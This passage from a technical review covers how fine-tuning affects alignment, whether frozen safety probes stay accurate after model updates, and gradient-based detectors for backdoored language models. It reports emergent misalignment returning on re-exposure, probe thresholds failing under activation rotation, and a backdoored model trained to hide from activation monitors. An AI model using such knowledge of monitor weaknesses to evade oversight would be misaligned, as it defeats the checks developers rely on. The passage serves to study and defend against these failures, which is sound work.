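| Results equivalent to the original model | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Unclear | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

SFT changed alignment much more. Of the 60 results, 28 moved in the desirable direction and 30 in the undesirable one.

The difference fits the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that SFT moves the kernel much further than RLVR. But Elcock and colleagues did not measure a kernel, so their results don't show that kernel drift causes alignment drift. A simpler explanation is that RLVR moves the model less overall, which would keep both the kernel and the behaviour close to where they started. A stable kernel also does not imply stable behaviour. A lazy model can learn to stop refusing harmful requests while its kernel hardly changes, and a developer would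 want to forecast that loss of refusals.

Elcock and colleagues found that a penalty on changes in the model's predictions reduced the drift from SFT. In the two models they tested, the average change fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 2.29 with the strongest one. The penalty also undid some of the improvements.

They also measured the distance between the models' average activations for examples with and without each of seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking. SFT brought these averages closer together for several concepts, while RLVR mostly left them unchanged. The absolute correlations between changes in this distance and changes in behaviour ranged from 0.57 to 0.95.

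This is evidence that changes in alignment come with changes in internal features, which counts against the view that fine-tuning only reweights them. However, the reported changes can be modest. In one lightly penalised run, the distance for refusal was 87% of its original value, and even a lazy network can produce small changes of this kind. The correlations also do not establish whether the features changed the behaviour or both changed together.

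### Misalignment that returns on re-exposure

In some of the SFT runs, a behaviour partly recovered later in training while the activations kept moving away from those of the original model. Behaviour can therefore look normal again even though the model has not returned to its original state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) studies a more worrying form of this, in which misalignment seems to have gone but comes back quickly.

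They define an alignment score S as the probability that the model gives an aligned response. In the simplest case, where a response is a single token, one training step changes it by:

ΔS ≈ η · S · (1 − S) · (p⁺ − p⁻)ᵀ · K · (p_data − p_model)

Here p_model contains the model's probability for each token, and p_data contains the corresponding probabilities in the training data. Counting only the aligned tokens in p_model gives p⁺, and counting only the misaligned ones gives p⁻. The kernel K determines how far the training data push the model along the direction that separates p⁺ from p⁻.

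Huang and colleagues call the part of the formula with p_data the driving force and the part with p_model the rebound force. If K is simply the identity matrix, the rebound force is:

−S · Σ(p⁺)² + (1 − S) · Σ(p⁻)²

For a mostly aligned model, S is close to 1 and the rebound force is negative, so it works against alignment. For a mostly misaligned model, the force is usually positive. The force is stronger when the probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. For example, Σ(p⁺)² is 1 if an aligned response always begins with the same token, and 0.1 if ten first tokens are equally likely.

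The experiments broadly matched this. Models that had learned safety from more uniform responses lost it faster in later training, even when that training used an ordinary instruction dataset. To study emergent misalignment, Huang and colleagues trained models on misaligned data, then on benign data, then on the misaligned data again. Misalignment fell sharply after a few benign steps. It returned faster in the second round of misaligned training, and the longer the first round had lasted, the faster it returned. The models began the last stage with about the same alignment scores, so a behavioural test at that point would hardly have distinguished them.

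Huang and colleagues derive their theory under Ren and Sutherland's assumption that the relative values in the kernel stay fairly stable. This assumption matters only for predictions across a whole stage of training. Huang and colleagues did not measure the kernel or the two forces in language models, and they describe their results as consistency evidence.

Misalignment could return quickly whether or not the features changed. In a linear model, whose features are fixed, benign training can restore the answers on the test prompts without undoing every change that the misaligned data caused, so the model has less to learn when those data come back. Changed features could also explain the quick return, for example if the first round of training made misaligned responses easier to represent. Comparing the kernels of two models with the same score but different training histories would help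 to distinguish these explanations.

### The missing test of a linearised model

None of the papers discussed here directly tests whether a linearised model becomes emergently misaligned. To test this, one could linearise an instruct model, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did with CLIP, train it on insecure code until it fits the data about as well as an ordinary fine-tuned model, and then ask both models the same questions unrelated to code.

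If the linearised model learned to write insecure code but stayed aligned elsewhere, emergent misalignment would probably depend on feature learning during fine-tuning. If it also became misaligned elsewhere, the gradients at the starting weights would be enough to produce the effect. A fixed kernel could still predict ordinary fine-tuning poorly, as the CLIP results showed.

The forecast would also have to be accurate for individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues' regression explains 22% to 52% of the variation between prompts using only a simple summary of their activations, although it is fitted to some scores from the fine-tuned model. A kernel forecast that matched those figures without using any such scores would be a much stronger result.

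## Whether activation probes stay accurate after fine-tuning

A linear probe scores an input by multiplying the model's activations by a fixed set of weights:

s(x) = w · h(x; θ) + b

A linear probe gives an input x the score w · h(x; θ) + b, where h(x; θ) is the activation vector at one layer, and w and b are the probe's weights and offset. The developer fits w and b at the model's original weights θ₀ and keeps using them after fine-tuning changes the weights to θ₁. The score of the same input then changes by w · (h(x; θ₁) − h(x; θ₀)), which is zero if the features have not changed. A frozen probe therefore depends on much the same condition as a fixed kernel, since both are linear models on features that the developer assumes to be constant. Probes also take far less compute to test than kernels, so there is more evidence about them.

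### What probes and kernels each miss

Activations are only part of what enters the NTK. Take a weight matrix that multiplies the activations h(x), and let g(x) be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the result. Ignoring the sum over token positions, the matrix contributes this to the kernel:

(h(x) · h(x′)) · (g(x) · g(x′))

A probe uses h but not g, which depends on the later layers. Fine-tuning could therefore change those layers a great deal without making the probe less accurate.

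A probe can also fail when the kernel has not changed. Suppose fine-tuning applied the same rotation to every activation vector at one layer and changed the weights of the next layers to compensate. The kernel's inner products and the model's outputs would stay the same, but w would point in the wrong direction. Real fine-tuning is unlikely to do exactly this, but the example shows that a high kernel cosine is weaker evidence than it looks for Malladi and colleagues' fixed-features condition, which requires each gradient to stay the same.

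Nor does a failed probe prove that training was rich, since a probe's reading can shift even in a lazy network.

### The staleness benchmark

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan trained probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. Three types of probe were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information in the text. A fourth, the refusal probe, was trained to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan fitted it five times on different subsets of the data.

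Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on refusals, and on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Not every quantised version existed for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations.

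| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The probes stayed accurate after quantisation, even though it alters nearly every weight. But quantisation is designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it.

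The 2,520 results include only eight fine-tuning runs. Six LoRA adapters, three for each model, produced both the 720 LoRA results and the merged results, and QLoRA added two more runs. When Duan retrained a safety adapter with three random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, which is large compared with a typical fall of 0.037. This variation is too small to explain the contrast with quantisation, but the exact percentages could easily differ for other adapters.

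The type of probe mattered about as much as the type of update.

| Probe | AUC before | Median change | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the quantised models. Under fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of the privacy probes lost 0.05 or more.

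Duan suggests that fine-tuning easily displaces the directions that encode personal information because activations vary little along them. Some of the adapters also retrained how the model handles text containing personal information. This retraining cannot fully explain why the personal-information probes lost accuracy, because other adapters retrained refusal directly and the refusal probes remained almost as accurate.

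Part of the difference arises because AUC is less sensitive to changes in class separation when it is near 1. If the scores of each class follow a bell curve, losing a fifth of the distance between the classes lowers an AUC of 0.993 by about 0.02 and an AUC of 0.848 by about 0.05. The same loss of separation would therefore count as a large drop for the privacy probe but go unnoticed for the refusal probe. The median changes differ by more than this effect explains, so the privacy probes are probably more fragile.

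Duan also used measurements made before the update to predict which probes would fail. On a family of updates the predictor had not been trained on, its rank correlation with the actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of averages. However, this test was made easier by counting LoRA and merged LoRA as separate families, although their results were nearly identical.

### Realignment without labels

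A developer can often repair a stale probe without labelling any new data:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, and record the activations h₀(x) and h₁(x).
2. Fit a matrix A that brings A · h₁(x) as close as possible to h₀(x) across those prompts.
3. Score new inputs with w · A · h₁(x) + b, using the old w and b.

In a targeted test of 216 combinations, 105 probes needed no repair and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard for a repair was lenient, requiring only that it recover at least half of the lost AUC or bring the AUC back above 0.70, but recovery was often close to complete. The realigned privacy probes reached an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Neither random rotations nor maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations repaired the probes.

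The realigned probe is itself a linear probe on the new activations, with weights Aᵀw. It can separate two kinds of prompt only if the new activations still separate them, so its success suggests that fine-tuning moved the features without erasing them. In support of this, new probes that Duan trained with labels on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC across 42 cases.

This does not quite prove that the same feature survived. The updated model still receives the same prompt, so a large matrix could rebuild a lost feature from others that usually accompany it, such as digits and names for personal information. Even if the feature survived, the model may have stopped using it.

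Freshly trained probes on other models give similar results. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that truth probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base version, however many labels the probes had. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probe accuracy on OLMo-2-7B rose from 79% to 95% during supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. In a separate run of 2,400 reinforcement-learning steps on code, the model's recall fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no trend. A model can evidently get worse at using information that is still easy to read from its activations.

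### Drift during continued training

Probes can fail much faster in a model that is still learning its features. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, for all three random seeds. The models were small, apparently eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on template stories. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift), fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations, restored the original performance in all nine cases tested. Only some of these cases involved a single model at two points in training, while the others moved a probe between separately trained models.

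Dingeto also tried simpler maps on three of the pairs. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and recovering nearly all of it required maps that also stretched the activations along 16 to 64 directions. Rotating the activations the same way for all inputs leaves the activation part of the kernel unchanged, but stretching them changes it. If larger models behave similarly, a kernel measurement would not detect much of the change that makes a probe inaccurate.

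Sometimes the information itself fades. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that made certain words easy for a linear probe to read, then continued ordinary training without it. After 2,000 steps, the AUC of freshly trained probes had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.80, close to the 0.78 of a model that never had the objective. Realignment could not have reversed this drop, because the probes were already newly trained.

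A probe's AUC can also fall because the model's beliefs have changed. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fitted truth probes to unmodified models and then fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents about invented organisations and products. In Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUC for telling real entities from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. But the probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real also rose from 1% to 55%, so a probe that tracked its beliefs should have changed its reading. In Llama-3.3-70B, the model's answers about fictional entities also shifted a lot, yet the AUC only fell from 0.84 to 0.82, so the probe evidently did not track the change in the answers.

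### Probes on distilled models

Some of the heaviest fine-tuning had the mildest effects on probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that contain similar alarming words. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples. The study also measured how far the safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, had rotated in each successor.

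| Base model | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change in AUC | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

After a turn of 35°, a probe loses only the part of the class separation that no longer lies along w. If two round clouds of activations turn by an angle θ, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the distance between them, which is 82% at 35°. On the distilled models the probes kept between 88% and 98%, more than expected from the angles, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that do not affect the probe. This fits the argument in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) that transferring a monitor between models requires only the structure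 visible to the probe to line up, not the entire hidden state. The classes were also slightly further apart in the successors than in the base models, which made up for some of the loss.

Probe directions may change most early in post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across the stages of OLMo training. The directions in the SFT, preference-tuned and final models were nearly identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. The base model's direction had a cosine with theirs of 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion (angles of about 44° and 34°).

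Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because, in a preliminary run, the available checkpoints had barely changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The probes stayed accurate, but the activations had changed too little to test them properly. Nguyen and colleagues may have found low kernel distances after reinforcement learning partly because their models had also changed little.

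Tsatsos used XSTest prompts, as did Duan's refusal probe, the most stable probe in the benchmark. This distinction might therefore be unusually robust, but another experiment on XSTest is evidence against that. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on 256 or 512 refusal examples, and standard probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUC on average across layers. The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement, because that average includes poor layers, whereas Tsatsos chose the best layer for each base model.

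Bakker and Louizos also built probes that should be unaffected when all the activations rotate together. These probes describe each input by the angles between its activation vector and those of a fixed set of example inputs in the same model, which a shared rotation leaves unchanged. They lost less accuracy after model updates than standard probes did, which is further evidence that shared rotations cause part of the loss.

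### A fixed threshold in two dimensions

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, but a deployed monitor has to decide which ones to flag. That decision can be much more fragile than the ranking, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose activations have two dimensions. Benign prompts form a round cloud centred at (0, 10), harmful prompts form one centred at (4, 10), and both have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The shared 10 represents what all prompts have in common. The probe reads the first coordinate and flags any prompt above 2.33, which catches 95% of harmful prompts and 1% of benign ones. Fine-tuning then rotates all the activations about the origin by an angle θ. The difference between the average harmful and benign scores becomes 4 cos θ. The rotation also shifts every score by 10 sin θ, up or down depending on its direction, because the shared component now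 affects the first coordinate.

| Rotation | AUC of the frozen probe | Benign prompts flagged, if scores rise | Harmful prompts caught, if scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 | 1% | 95% |
| 2° | 0.998 | 2.4% | 91% |
| 5° | 0.998 | 7.3% | 78% |
| 10° | 0.997 | 28% | 45% |
| 30° | 0.993 | 99.6% | under 0.1% |

Rotating the activations by 1.6° doubles the probe's false alarms, but the AUC does not fall by 0.05 until the rotation reaches 55°. The rotation does not change the inner products between activations, so a kernel built from them would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the original kernel at every angle.

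The shared part causes nearly all of the loss in accuracy. If the clouds were centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the false alarm rate would stay the same at any rotation, and the probe would still catch half of the harmful prompts after a rotation of 54°. This also explains why Tsatsos found rotations of 35° with so little effect on AUC, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUC.

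Both failures occur in real models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts and applied them to later releases or training stages of the same models. After instruction tuning of Mistral-7B, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1% to 15%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. Between two later versions of that model, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC. In 11 of the 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved. None of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

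Realignment is less reliable here. Shire and Kim tested it on 27 updates, including their own LoRA runs. It preserved the ranking every time, but the rate of false alarms was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with a regularised least-squares map, and in 13 of 27 with a pure rotation. One likely reason is that regularised regression pulls its predictions towards the average, which changes the spread of the scores. Passing 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold worked better. This brought false alarms to within about 2% of the intended rate, although the probe did not always catch as many harmful prompts as before the update.

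### Stale probes and stable kernels

These failures seem hard to reconcile with *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, where the kernel's cosine similarity to its initial value mostly stayed above 0.99 during LoRA fine-tuning.

Differences in run length explain only some of this. Dingeto's probes failed in small models whose features were probably still forming. Kernels also change quickly at that stage, so this failure doesn't really conflict with the kernel study. But Shire and Kim's LoRA runs on Mistral-7B were similar to the kernel study's, with the same rank of 16, a learning rate of 0.0002 and 25 to 400 steps. The damage to their thresholds was greatest after 25 steps and did not grow with the length of the run.

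The training data made a much larger difference. Shire and Kim trained on a general instruction dataset in one series of runs and on data about safe and unsafe answers in another. On a logarithmic scale, the errors in the false-alarm rate were five to seven times larger with the safety data. They trained only one model per dataset, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The kernel cosines come from specialised domains such as finance and law, not from the kinds of prompts that safety probes monitor, where the kernel may well have changed more.

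The two measures would disagree even on the same data, because a kernel cosine averages over every direction while a probe uses only one. If Duan is right that personal information lies in directions with little variation, a privacy probe could fail even though the cosine barely changed.

Shire and Kim came close to testing this with centred kernel alignment, the cosine between two models' matrices of activation inner products after removing the averages. Between the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet false alarms roughly tripled. This kernel contains only activations and no gradients, but the result shows that a probe's threshold can fail even when the kernel cosine is nearly perfect. High cosines in the kernel study are therefore no reason to trust an old probe, and the failures in Duan's benchmark do not show that the kernel changed.

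### Probes and kernels on the same checkpoints

A direct test would treat the probe's score as an extra output of the model. One training step on x′ changes the score at x by:

Δs(x) ≈ −η · ℓ′ · ∇s(x) · ∇f(x′)

The product of the two gradients is a cross-task kernel like the one Li and colleagues used for subliminal learning, except that it connects the model's training output to the probe. Training with Adam would again require the sign version. Before any fine-tuning, a researcher could compute this kernel at the pretrained weights, add up its effects over the planned run, and forecast the probe's new score for every benign and harmful prompt. The false-alarm rate could then be estimated from those scores.

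The researcher could take checkpoints from the same comparison of SFT and RLVR that would settle the question of kernel drift, and add a run of SFT on safety data. At each checkpoint, they would measure the kernel, the frozen probe's AUC and false-alarm rate, and the AUC of a newly trained probe. The forecast would again have to be more accurate than assuming no change, which is hard after an RLVR run that changes the model little and easy after SFT on safety data.

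If a frozen probe failed after fine-tuning but the forecast from the pretrained weights correctly predicted its new scores, the failure would be compatible with a fixed kernel, and a developer could correct the probe's threshold in advance. If only a kernel recomputed during fine-tuning could account for the new scores, the gradients must have changed, and the failure would be evidence against the fixed kernel. If a newly trained probe also failed, the information would no longer be linearly readable, and no correction to the old probe would help.

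## Whether gradient-based anomaly detectors stay valid

A frozen probe fails when fine-tuning moves the one direction it depends on. Some newer detectors avoid fixed directions by comparing how the model's losses on different inputs respond to changes in the weights, so they are closely related to the NTK. They are designed for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that the model produced through an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. For example, an image classifier might label a picture "aeroplane" because it shows wings, or because it contains a small checkerboard that an attacker trained the model to associate with aeroplanes. The developer defines normal processing with a trusted set of inputs that the model is known to handle in the ordinary way.

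### Influence functions as a reweighted kernel

The detectors build on influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example more weight would change the trained model. Suppose training has reached weights θ* that minimise the average loss L, and let C be the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*, which describes its curvature. If the developer adds a small extra weight ε to the loss ℓ on example x′, the new minimum θ(ε) satisfies:

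∇L(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇ℓ(x′; θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating at ε = 0 gives the movement of the weights, and the chain rule gives the change in the output at x:

dθ/dε = −C⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(x′)

df(x)/dε = −∇f(x)ᵀ · C⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(x′) = −ℓ′ · ∇f(x)ᵀ · C⁻¹ · ∇f(x′)

The change from a single training step was −η · ℓ′ · ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), and an influence function differs only in replacing the learning rate η with C⁻¹. It is therefore an NTK-like inner product in which flat directions count for more, because the weights can move far along them before the average loss rises much.

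In neural networks, C usually has no inverse because the loss is flat in some directions, so researchers usually replace it with C + γI. As γ grows, the curvature matters less and the result approaches a multiple of the plain kernel. Inverting such a large matrix also takes too much computation, so researchers approximate the inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) did this for language models with up to 52 billion weights. Other methods stay closer to the kernel. TRAK linearises the model with its empirical NTK and applies a simplified curvature correction, while gradient similarity omits curvature.

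### Losses at nearby weights

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the inverse Hessian by sampling many sets of weights θ near θ*, with probability proportional to exp(−βL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²). A larger β favours low loss more strongly, and a larger γ keeps the samples closer to θ*. The Bayesian influence of one example on another is minus the covariance of their losses over these samples. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, training more on one example should lower the loss on the other.

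Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two losses at θ*, H₁ and H₂ their matrices of second derivatives, and S = (βC + γI)⁻¹. If the sampled weights roughly follow a bell curve, then:

covariance ≈ g₁ᵀ · S · g₂ + ½ · trace(H₁ · S · H₂ · S) + higher-order terms

The first term is the ordinary influence function with added damping. A kernel built from gradients at θ* leaves out all the later terms. For example, suppose a model has one weight w, trained to w = 0, and two examples both have the loss w²/2. Both gradients are zero at w = 0, so the kernel between the examples is zero. But their losses always rise together, and if w is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ², their covariance is σ⁴/2.

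The second derivatives also determine how gradients change as the weights move. The Bayesian version therefore includes some of the feature change that a fixed kernel ignores, though only within the small region it samples.

### The detector step by step

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) turned this covariance into a detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. The detector needs the trained weights and some trusted inputs, but not the original training data.

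1. Divide the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which guides the search for nearby weights, and a reference set. The language-model experiments used 4,096 and 313 inputs respectively.
2. Record the model's own answer to each reference and test input. The detector measures the loss on this answer, because nobody has labelled the correct one.
3. Start at the trained weights and take many small, noisy gradient steps on the sampling set, with a constant pull back towards the start.
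4. After each step, compute the loss on every reference and test input. Each input ends up with a list of losses, called a loss trace.
5. Correlate each test input's trace with those of the reference inputs and average the results. A low average marks the input as anomalous.

A small change in the weights along a direction of high curvature damages normal behaviour, so a backdoor that leaves the model's ordinary accuracy intact should lie mostly in flat directions. In the first-order formula, gradients along separate directions of curvature have zero covariance, so normal and backdoored inputs should have nearly uncorrelated traces.

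Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute the curvature exactly. They needed 208 directions to capture 90% of the squared length of normal gradients, compared with 1,605 for backdoored ones. But their theory requires a combined measure of overlap and spread to exceed 1, and it did so only narrowly, at 1.15. The argument also seems less likely to hold for unwanted behaviour that reuses the model's normal mechanisms, as sycophancy might.

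Curvature may play a smaller part in practice than in the theory. In the language-model experiments, γ was 50,000 and the weight on the average loss, β, was 10. A direction would need a curvature of 5,000 for its influence on the covariance to be halved, and few directions are likely to be that sharp. To first order, S is then nearly a multiple of the identity matrix. For answers of a single token, the correlation becomes:

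score(x, x′) ≈ K(x, x′) / √(K(x, x) · K(x′, x′))

This is the empirical NTK with the gradient lengths divided out. The higher-order terms may still matter, but much of the detector's success could come from a kernel computed at the trained weights.

### Backdoors in image and language models

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. They used a defence rating that rises as the attack succeeds less often and falls with any loss of ordinary accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. The best version of the detector averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method, STRIP, which blends each image with others and checks how much the prediction changes.

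That result is for training sets in which the attacker had altered 5% of the images. With only 0.1% altered, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59. The 0.93 also comes from the best of three ways of combining correlations; a plain average scored 0.89. Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which a developer who has never seen the attack could not do.

In the language-model tests, a trigger made the model reply with one short hostile sentence. The trigger was either a fixed tag or a user biography describing a software engineer. The table compares the AUROC of gradient-based detection with that of the best of four detectors that use activations.

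| Trigger, model and number of training examples | Best activation-based detector | Loss-trace detector |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2-2B, 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2-2B, 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography, Gemma 2-2B, 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

It also scored 1.000 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

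The test behind these high scores is easier than it looks. Every anomalous reply was the same hostile sentence, which a simple text filter would have caught. Because the detector computes its losses on the reply, it could separate anomalous replies from normal ones by their text, without detecting any difference in how the model produced them.

The detector is also slow. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. In the image tests, 250 samples of the weights worked nearly as well as the full number, so the detector could probably be made faster. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector on every input and using theirs only on the inputs that the fast one flags.

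### Models with two sets of rules

"Quirky" models provide a better test because their normal and anomalous outputs look alike. Developers fine-tune them to answer correctly when the prompt names the character Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule increases the first digit of the sum by one, and the model answers "True" or "False" for either character.

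In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a wide range of detectors, most of them based on activations, on such models. Their trusted sets contained only easy questions answered normally, and the test questions were hard. The table gives AUROC (0.5 is chance) for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B: average / best detector | Llama 3.1 8B: average / best detector |
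|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 / 1.000 | 0.932 / 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 / 1.000 | 0.921 / 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 / 0.987 | 0.494 / 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 / 0.760 | 0.528 / 0.741 |

No detector worked well on every task and model. On some tasks, Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule for sentiment, but most detectors still did no better than chance there. The population result is harder to interpret because the balance of true and false answers changed completely between the trusted and test sets.

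Keenan and colleagues scored a perfect 1.0 on quirky models, but they tested only addition, where Johnston and colleagues' best detectors also reached 1.0. They did not use harder questions at test time, and they used a version of their method that compares all the test inputs with one another. Their prompts also named only Alice and Bob, so a detector could separate the two groups by name alone. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 for each role, detection became harder on most tasks. No one has yet tried a loss-trace detector on the sentiment task with varied names, which would be a much fairer comparison.

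There is some reason to expect gradients to improve anomaly detection. Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that use gradients to estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer. These did worse overall than activation-based detectors, but sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation-based detectors failed.

### Detection after a model update

Feature learning before the detector is built does not invalidate it. The detector samples around the trained weights, much as a recomputed kernel uses the current weights, and the method does not require features to have stayed fixed during training.

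If the developer later updates the model, they have to sample again around the new weights, because the stored loss traces were recorded at weights near the old ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise treats influence scores in general as incomparable across checkpoints, because each score describes the loss around its own checkpoint's weights.

Recomputing the scores has an advantage over keeping a probe when the activations undergo a shared rotation that later layers undo. The rotation leaves the kernel unchanged, so to first order it doesn't change the detector's correlations. Uniform growth of the kernel also cancels out of the correlations.

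As with a frozen probe, the old threshold can be wrong even if the ranking has not changed. The developer can reset the threshold on trusted inputs, which is one of the ways Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing it initially.

An update could also change how the model processes the trusted inputs, and recomputing the scores would then include the new behaviour in the baseline for normal. A test on image models gives some idea of how much this could weaken detection. When 5% of the reference inputs contained the backdoor trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

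Keenan and colleagues report no test in which they calibrate the detector, update the model and then reuse the old scores or threshold. The closest evidence comes from their series of Gemma checkpoints, where AUROC stayed at 0.999 or above as the backdoor became more established. This suggests that a recomputed detector can keep working during fine-tuning. It doesn't show that an old threshold would still work, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

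The best measurements of stale gradients come from data selection. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA and scored 10,000 candidate examples by how well their gradients matched those of a target task. They compared scores based on candidate gradients from 40 steps earlier with scores based on recomputed gradients. The rank correlation was between 0.952 and 0.991, but the older gradients missed 10% to 22% of the examples that the recomputed scores placed in the top tenth. In a longer run with Qwen, they recovered 86% of the top tenth after 40 steps and 69% after 240.

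As with kernel cosines, agreement was high on average but lower at the extreme, which is the part an anomaly detector depends on. Completely stale scores would probably do even worse, because Su and colleagues recomputed the target's gradients each time. Recomputing only the top 30% of candidates recovered the correct top tenth in all seven settings. A developer could likewise recompute scores for only the most suspicious inputs, but might miss an anomaly whose old score looked normal.

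Gradients seem to change most at the start of fine-tuning. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) found that gradient directions in Llama 2-7B could change substantially in the early steps and then quickly stabilised. Even a short update may therefore make scores computed before it unreliable.

Influence can even change sign during pretraining. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to learn the properties of animals and plants. The "dog" example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered that learning once it began separating mammals from birds. In Pythia models, the influence between opening and closing brackets and similar markers also reversed early in pretraining. If an update reversed the correlations a detector relies on, normal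 inputs could begin to look anomalous.

### Influence estimates in fine-tuned models

Even freshly computed influence estimates can be poor for language models. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times on random halves of a dataset and measured how well influence estimates predicted the resulting losses. The correlation was 0.22 for EK-FAC (a standard approximation of the inverse curvature) and 0.20 for gradient similarity. The Bayesian version reached 0.11, even after a wide search for good settings, although it did about as well as EK-FAC on image models.

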